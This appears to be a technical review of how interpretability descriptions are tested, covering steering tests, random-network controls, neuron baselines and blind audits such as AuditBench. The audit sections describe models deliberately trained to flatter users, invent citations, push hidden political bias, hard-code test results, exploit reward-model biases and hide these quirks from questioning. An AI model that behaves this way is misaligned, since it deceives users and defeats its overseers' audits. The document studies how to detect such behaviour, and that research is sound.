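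Jørgensen and Hansen found that the judge also made mistakes, giving a concept score of 0 to some answers that matched the label or came close. They call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for checking labels than for running a product.

A result from a very different model also suggests that a unit's label is a poor guide to its effect. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, trained a model with a separate input for 844 described units, built from sparse autoencoder features. To steer the model towards a new concept, they chose units whose descriptions resembled a one-sentence description of it. The resulting vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.03 to one fitted on labelled text. A correction learned from other concepts raised this to 0.41. The crude method of comparing sentences may explain some of the initial mismatch.

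### A blind matching test

In a simpler test, a judge matches steered text to a description. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a model continue openings such as "I think" while they steered one feature, then did the same with two random features. They gave a judge the three sets of text and the first feature's description, and the judge had to pick the set that feature produced. A judge guessing at random would be right a third of the time. For features in Gemma 2's residual stream, the judge was right 49% of the time with labels written from active excerpts and 57% with labels from the logit lens. Combining both kinds of evidence raised the best result to about 66%. Boggust and colleagues used a related score from Puri and colleagues, in which a judge decides whether the description matches what the model writes when the feature is strengthened and when it is ablated.

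The test also works the other way round, with one set of texts and several descriptions. Suppose a researcher steers 20 components, one at a time, at equal KL divergence. For each one, the judge sees the steered texts and five descriptions in random order, one written for that component and four for others. A judge who guesses will get four right on average. If the judge gets 11 right, the probability of doing at least that well by guessing is

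P = Σₖ₌₁₁²⁰ C(20, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0006

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 20 components. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but the result is much less precise about how good the descriptions are. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 77%. Some of the 11 are probably lucky guesses as well. A judge who recognised nine components and guessed the other 11 would also get about 11 right on average.

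The calculation assumes 20 independent trials. If the researcher had instead used four components with five sets of texts each, the judge could get 11 right by recognising two components every time and making one lucky guess. The probability of recognising at least two of four components by chance is 0.18. The alternative descriptions also need to be similar to the correct one. If "German text" is the only description of a language among the five, the judge will choose it for Spanish text too.

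Even a perfect score would not establish what activates a component or how it affects the output. Suppose steering makes the model write German and the judge correctly picks "detects German text and continues it in German". The component might instead be active on English travel writing about Berlin, or on requests for a translation. Steering sets the activation by hand, so the steered texts don't show what normally activates the component, or whether it raises the probability of German words directly or through later neurons. Claims about a model's beliefs have the same problem. Šekrst and Geld point out that the state altered in the "reward" to "penalty" experiment could have been a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output.

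To choose between competing descriptions of a component, a researcher needs an experiment whose outcome depends on which one is correct. If the component detects German and the model relies on it, it should be active on ordinary German text, and ablating it there should make the model's predictions worse. If it responds to travel writing about Berlin, it should be inactive on a German tax form and active on an English-language guidebook to Berlin.

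## Controls, simple baselines and blind audits

A description can fit its component well and still reflect nothing that the model learned in training. To rule this out, a researcher needs to know what the same procedure produces when there is nothing to find. Testing simpler methods is just as important. If labelling plain neurons works as well as labelling learned components, or if asking the model works as well as reading its weights, the more elaborate method adds little.

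### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analyzed the scans with a standard method of the time. Several spots in the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the photographs. The method tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

A meaningless label for a component can pass a test by chance. Suppose this happens 1% of the time. If a researcher labels 10,000 components and all the labels are meaningless, about 100 will pass. If 500 labels pass, up to a fifth could have passed by chance, and the labels themselves don't show which. Writing five labels per component and keeping the best raises the rate of chance passes to almost 5% if the five are independent.

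Standard statistical corrections for this use each label's p-value, the probability that a meaningless label would score at least as well. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the 10,000 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05 × k/10,000, and accepts the k labels with the smallest p-values. On average, at most about 5% of the accepted labels are then flukes. To accept 500 labels, for example, the 500th p-value must be at most 0.0025.

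Luck is the easier half of the problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that an explanation of a network is a statistical estimate, inferred from limited data under assumptions, and so needs a null hypothesis. The null hypothesis describes what the method would find in a network without the relevant mechanism. Neuroscientists can't easily build a brain like that, but anyone can randomise a network's weights and run the whole procedure again. With B randomised networks, the p-value is

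p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 randomised networks match the trained network's score, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With B randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 networks are enough for a single claim at the 5% level, but a p-value of 0.0025 requires 399.

The paper applies this test to linear probes on BERT, an older language model. At every layer, a probe could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but not significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. This is probably because the probes use an average of each sentence's activations. Even in a random network, that average contains some information about which words are in the sentence, and a word like "awful" is enough to identify a negative review. For parts of speech, probes beat the randomised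 copies only at the middle layers.

In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia 160M's activations on their names. The model's embeddings, before any layer had processed them, explained about 45% of the variance. Passing them through randomised layers lowered this to about 38%, while the last trained layers did clearly better than the randomised ones. The trained layers therefore add something, but comparing them only with guessing would overstate how much, because some of the geography was already in the embeddings.

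The choice of null depends on what is being tested. Randomising the layers but keeping the embeddings tests whether the layers contribute anything, and using a partly trained checkpoint tests whether late training does. For a LoRA trained on reasoning, a sensible null is a second LoRA of the same rank, trained on unrelated text. If the second LoRA's components also received labels such as "hesitation" and "turns in an argument", those labels would be poor evidence of what training on reasoning had added.

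Comparison with a null, such as a random network, can't show which of several good explanations is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a toy network in which units A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Keeping only A or only B reproduces the output perfectly, so "A produces the output" and "B produces the output" would both beat any random network. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, which rules out the explanation with only B. The same experiment on B rules out the explanation with only A. Without such experiments, researchers can conclude only that either unit is enough to reproduce the output.

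### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the random-network control on automatic labels. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, then tried to tell from each label whether the marked tokens in a text were the right ones.

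In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, but among the smallest models the randomised networks scored lower. When the researchers replaced every token's embedding with fresh random noise, scores dropped to near chance. A network can therefore fail the test, but being untrained is not enough to make it fail.

A randomised network still gives the same word a similar activation each time, so an autoencoder can find features for single words. One such feature was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and the describer labelled it as representing people or entities with authority over something. Another was active on "trainers", and its label mentioned people who train others, although one of the texts was about running shoes. The correct labels were "the word 'Stark'" and "the word 'trainers'". These would pass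 a test on held-out text, but they would describe the text rather than anything the network had learned.

Heap and colleagues did find that trained and randomised models differed in how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models but stayed low in randomised ones. Only trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their labels, so scores would be more informative if they were reported separately for one-word features and broader ones. The researchers are also careful to say that the result doesn't mean autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

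Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. One baseline fixed the features' output directions at random values. Another fixed the encoder weights that determine which contexts activate each feature. A third let the output directions move during training, but only as long as their cosine similarity with their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. The paper summarises the comparison on real models like this:

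| Measure | Fully trained | Random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third baseline is only partly random, because its directions have plenty of room to learn. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 to some other, useful direction. Two unrelated directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. In the stricter baselines, training still adjusts the rest of the autoencoder. Even so, the results show that a label score of 0.90 is weak evidence that a method has found the directions the model uses.

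They also tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, while the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common, so a list of labelled features could miss a rarely used backdoor.

### Plain neurons

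Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders largely because neurons seemed too hard to label. Several groups reopened that question in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposing as a working hypothesis that a network's own neurons are its natural building blocks. Much of the essay concerns image models. Almost no neurons were easy to interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, but 99% to 100% were easy to interpret after ordinary changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

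A companion paper in November tested neuron descriptions in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and write a description. With a description, a judge could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, as earlier label tests showed, so the other two results are more convincing:

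- A model wrote texts from the descriptions that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.
- The researchers removed a neuron's strong activations and substituted values that a judge had predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.

The second test is unusually demanding because it requires the label to predict the activation at each token and weights errors by how much they harm the model's output. But it covers only strong activations, where neurons are easiest to describe.

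Some of the old difficulty in interpreting neurons came from describing only what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that contributes the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two contexts have little in common, and the neuron's existing automatic label doesn't mention John. In the paper's samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the model's running sum at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. That supports giving one description of what a neuron contributes in a given context, though the neuron could still contribute different things in different contexts.

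The number of descriptions a reader would need is a separate problem. Tigges and colleagues found that discarding the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each token in a Qwen model raised loss by only 2.9%, but they tested no other model. Cammarata had estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to both, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same increase in loss. The share of neurons needed fell with size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many per token. Even in the Qwen model, keeping 7.8% means keeping 320 neurons in each layer, so the explanation of a single prediction would be very long even if every neuron had a perfect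 label.

Neurons are a strong baseline for practical tasks. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods. These neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword search. Neurons also need no training, and they introduce no reconstruction error because they are part of the model itself.

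Anyone who proposes a new kind of component should also label neurons for comparison, using the same describer, evidence and judge. Old neuron scores aren't a fair baseline because many come from weaker describers that were given only activating texts, so a new method could beat them just by using a better describer. The study of 448 rank-one LoRA components included a neuron comparison of this kind.

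### Reading the text or asking the model

An even simpler baseline for describers of activations is a model that reads the original text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compares this baseline with two describers on questions that earlier work had used to evaluate describers. The questions cover six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Patchscopes, which requires no training, inserts an activation into a prompt. LIT finetunes a model to answer questions about activations. The baseline is the same kind of model, given the text and the question but no activations.

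| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Text and question only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

These are average accuracies over the six categories. The describers may well have used information inside the activations, but their accuracy can't establish this, because the questions can be answered without the activations. The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstruction alone. On most categories, this did about as well as LIT. A describer could therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

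A better question is one that the describer and the model under study would answer differently. When the researchers gave the describer knowledge that the model under study lacked, the describer often answered from its own knowledge. An auditor who asks what a model knows about making a weapon could therefore be told what the describer knows instead.

The matching baseline for a describer of weight changes is to question the finetuned model or read samples of its output. Diff Interpretation Tuning did far better than questioning when the trigger was unknown, but only about as well when the questions included it, so its advantage comes from not needing the trigger. A fair baseline gets as many guesses and as much computing as the describer, and access to everything else the auditor would have.

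### AuditBench

Blind audits test whether a method helps someone reach the right conclusion. One group plants a behaviour in a model, and an investigator has to find it without being told what it is. A human team can audit each model only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent as the investigator, so it can repeat the audit with different tools.

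Their 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 behaviours. One model always flatters the user. Others invent citations about AI safety, quietly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, or give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. For each behaviour there are four models, from two ways of planting it and two ways of hiding it:

- **Planting.** Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that show the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents that describe it, in the form of reports on fictional evaluations.
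- **Hiding.** The researchers searched for prompts that made a model confess, and had another model rewrite the confessions to remove them. They then trained the model either to imitate the rewritten replies or, with a method called KTO, to prefer them to the confessions as well.

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target and write its system prompt, and in most configurations it has one extra tool. After 25,000 tokens of work it submits ten guesses, and another model decides whether any of them captures the behaviour. Each combination of target and tool gets 16 runs.

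This test is lenient because it allows ten guesses. An agent could score 29% without sending the target any messages if a stock list of guesses, such as flattery, deference and self-promotion, happened to cover four of the 14 behaviours. Differences between tools are therefore more informative than the scores themselves, and an agent that guesses without messaging the target would be a good control.

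| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of the answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In each of the three best tools, a helper model writes a varied batch of inputs and returns all the target model's outputs. None of these tools uses the target's internals. Without the helper, the three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, at 34.5% to 35.0%. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.

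Whether the five tools that use a model's internals helped depended on how the model was trained. On models trained first on documents and then to imitate rewritten replies, they averaged 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained with KTO, they scored 3 to 4 points lower than chat. Activation oracles were one of the two best tools, while the logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little.

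One success for sparse autoencoders was with a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. Using chat alone, the agent identified this scepticism in one of 16 runs. With the features' labels it succeeded in eight, because labels about AI governance led it to ask about specific laws. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two of the tools that only generate prompts. This target was one of the 12 on which the researchers had developed their tools, so the result probably overstates how well all of them work.

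A relevant label doesn't always lead to the right answer. One target model fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder's labels came close to this behaviour by mentioning the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Accurate descriptions can fail in an audit because the investigator doesn't know how to use them, so a poor audit result doesn't show that the descriptions are wrong.

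More recent describers have done better. But the introspection adapter's 59% is almost the same as the 58.0% for text completion in the table, so its lead over other tools may depend on how well each group set up the tools it compared against. The describers in *LoRAcles* have the best results so far and can also identify some behaviours from full finetunes.

### The model that exploits a reward model

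Another audit uses a single, more complicated target, a model that Marks and colleagues trained to exploit the biases of a reward model. Three of four human teams discovered the trained model's hidden objective. This audit is harder than those in AuditBench because the investigator has to work out what the model's odd habits have in common, not just list them. Shenoy and colleagues tried their introspection adapter on the same model.

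Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this task to agents equipped with natural language autoencoders. These agents found the root cause more often than agents with the baseline tools. They could also succeed without access to the data that had made the model misaligned, using an autoencoder that had not been trained on that data.

Withholding the training data makes the result much stronger, because when a model learns its behaviour from documents that describe it, an investigator with those documents can search them for the answer. A description method may then seem to work when it has only suggested a search term. If a study does allow access to training data, it should include an agent that can search the data but has no tool for looking inside the model. Success without the data also matters in practice, since outside auditors often don't have it. But the audit covers only one target,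 so repeating it many times doesn't show how reliable the agents would be on another.

### Planted and natural behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Their targets are narrow finetunes, and earlier work found that such finetuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A trait that emerged gradually over months of varied training might not produce such a change. The describers in *LoRAcles* are also less useful beyond narrow finetunes.

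AuditBench provides evidence that the way a behaviour is planted greatly affects how well tools can find it. Across tools, the average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups have the same 14 behaviours. Text completion found over 80% of the behaviours planted through documents, probably because a model trained on documents will write similar ones when it has no chat to respond to. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. If changing the training recipe can remove nearly all of a tool's advantage, its score on planted behaviours is a poor predictor of how well it will find natural ones.

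Natural behaviours may not always be harder, though. The AuditBench models had extra training to stop them disclosing their quirks, which most models with natural quirks don't get. A model accidentally trained to flatter may flatter everyone and disclose it when asked.

Descriptions have also helped with behaviours that nobody planted, such as the replies in Russian that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced to faulty training data. When they replaced "vodka", the prompt's one obvious cue, with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so the descriptions had provided information that the obvious explanation didn't. In the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, descriptions of training transcripts revealed reasoning about grading that the model hadn't written down.

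Questioning may not remain successful either. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less effective as models do more thinking without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. This is a good reason to keep developing internal methods that perform worse than questioning today, although it isn't evidence that their descriptions are accurate.

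Natural cases can't replace planted ones, because researchers tend to publish the investigations that worked. The faulty Russian data shows that descriptions can lead to a real cause, but nobody knows how many other problems in the same model the descriptions left out. When auditors plant a behaviour, they can check whether the descriptions missed it. An audit of a new description method could therefore plant each behaviour in several ways, including some that the method's developers have never seen, and add models with nothing planted to count false alarms.
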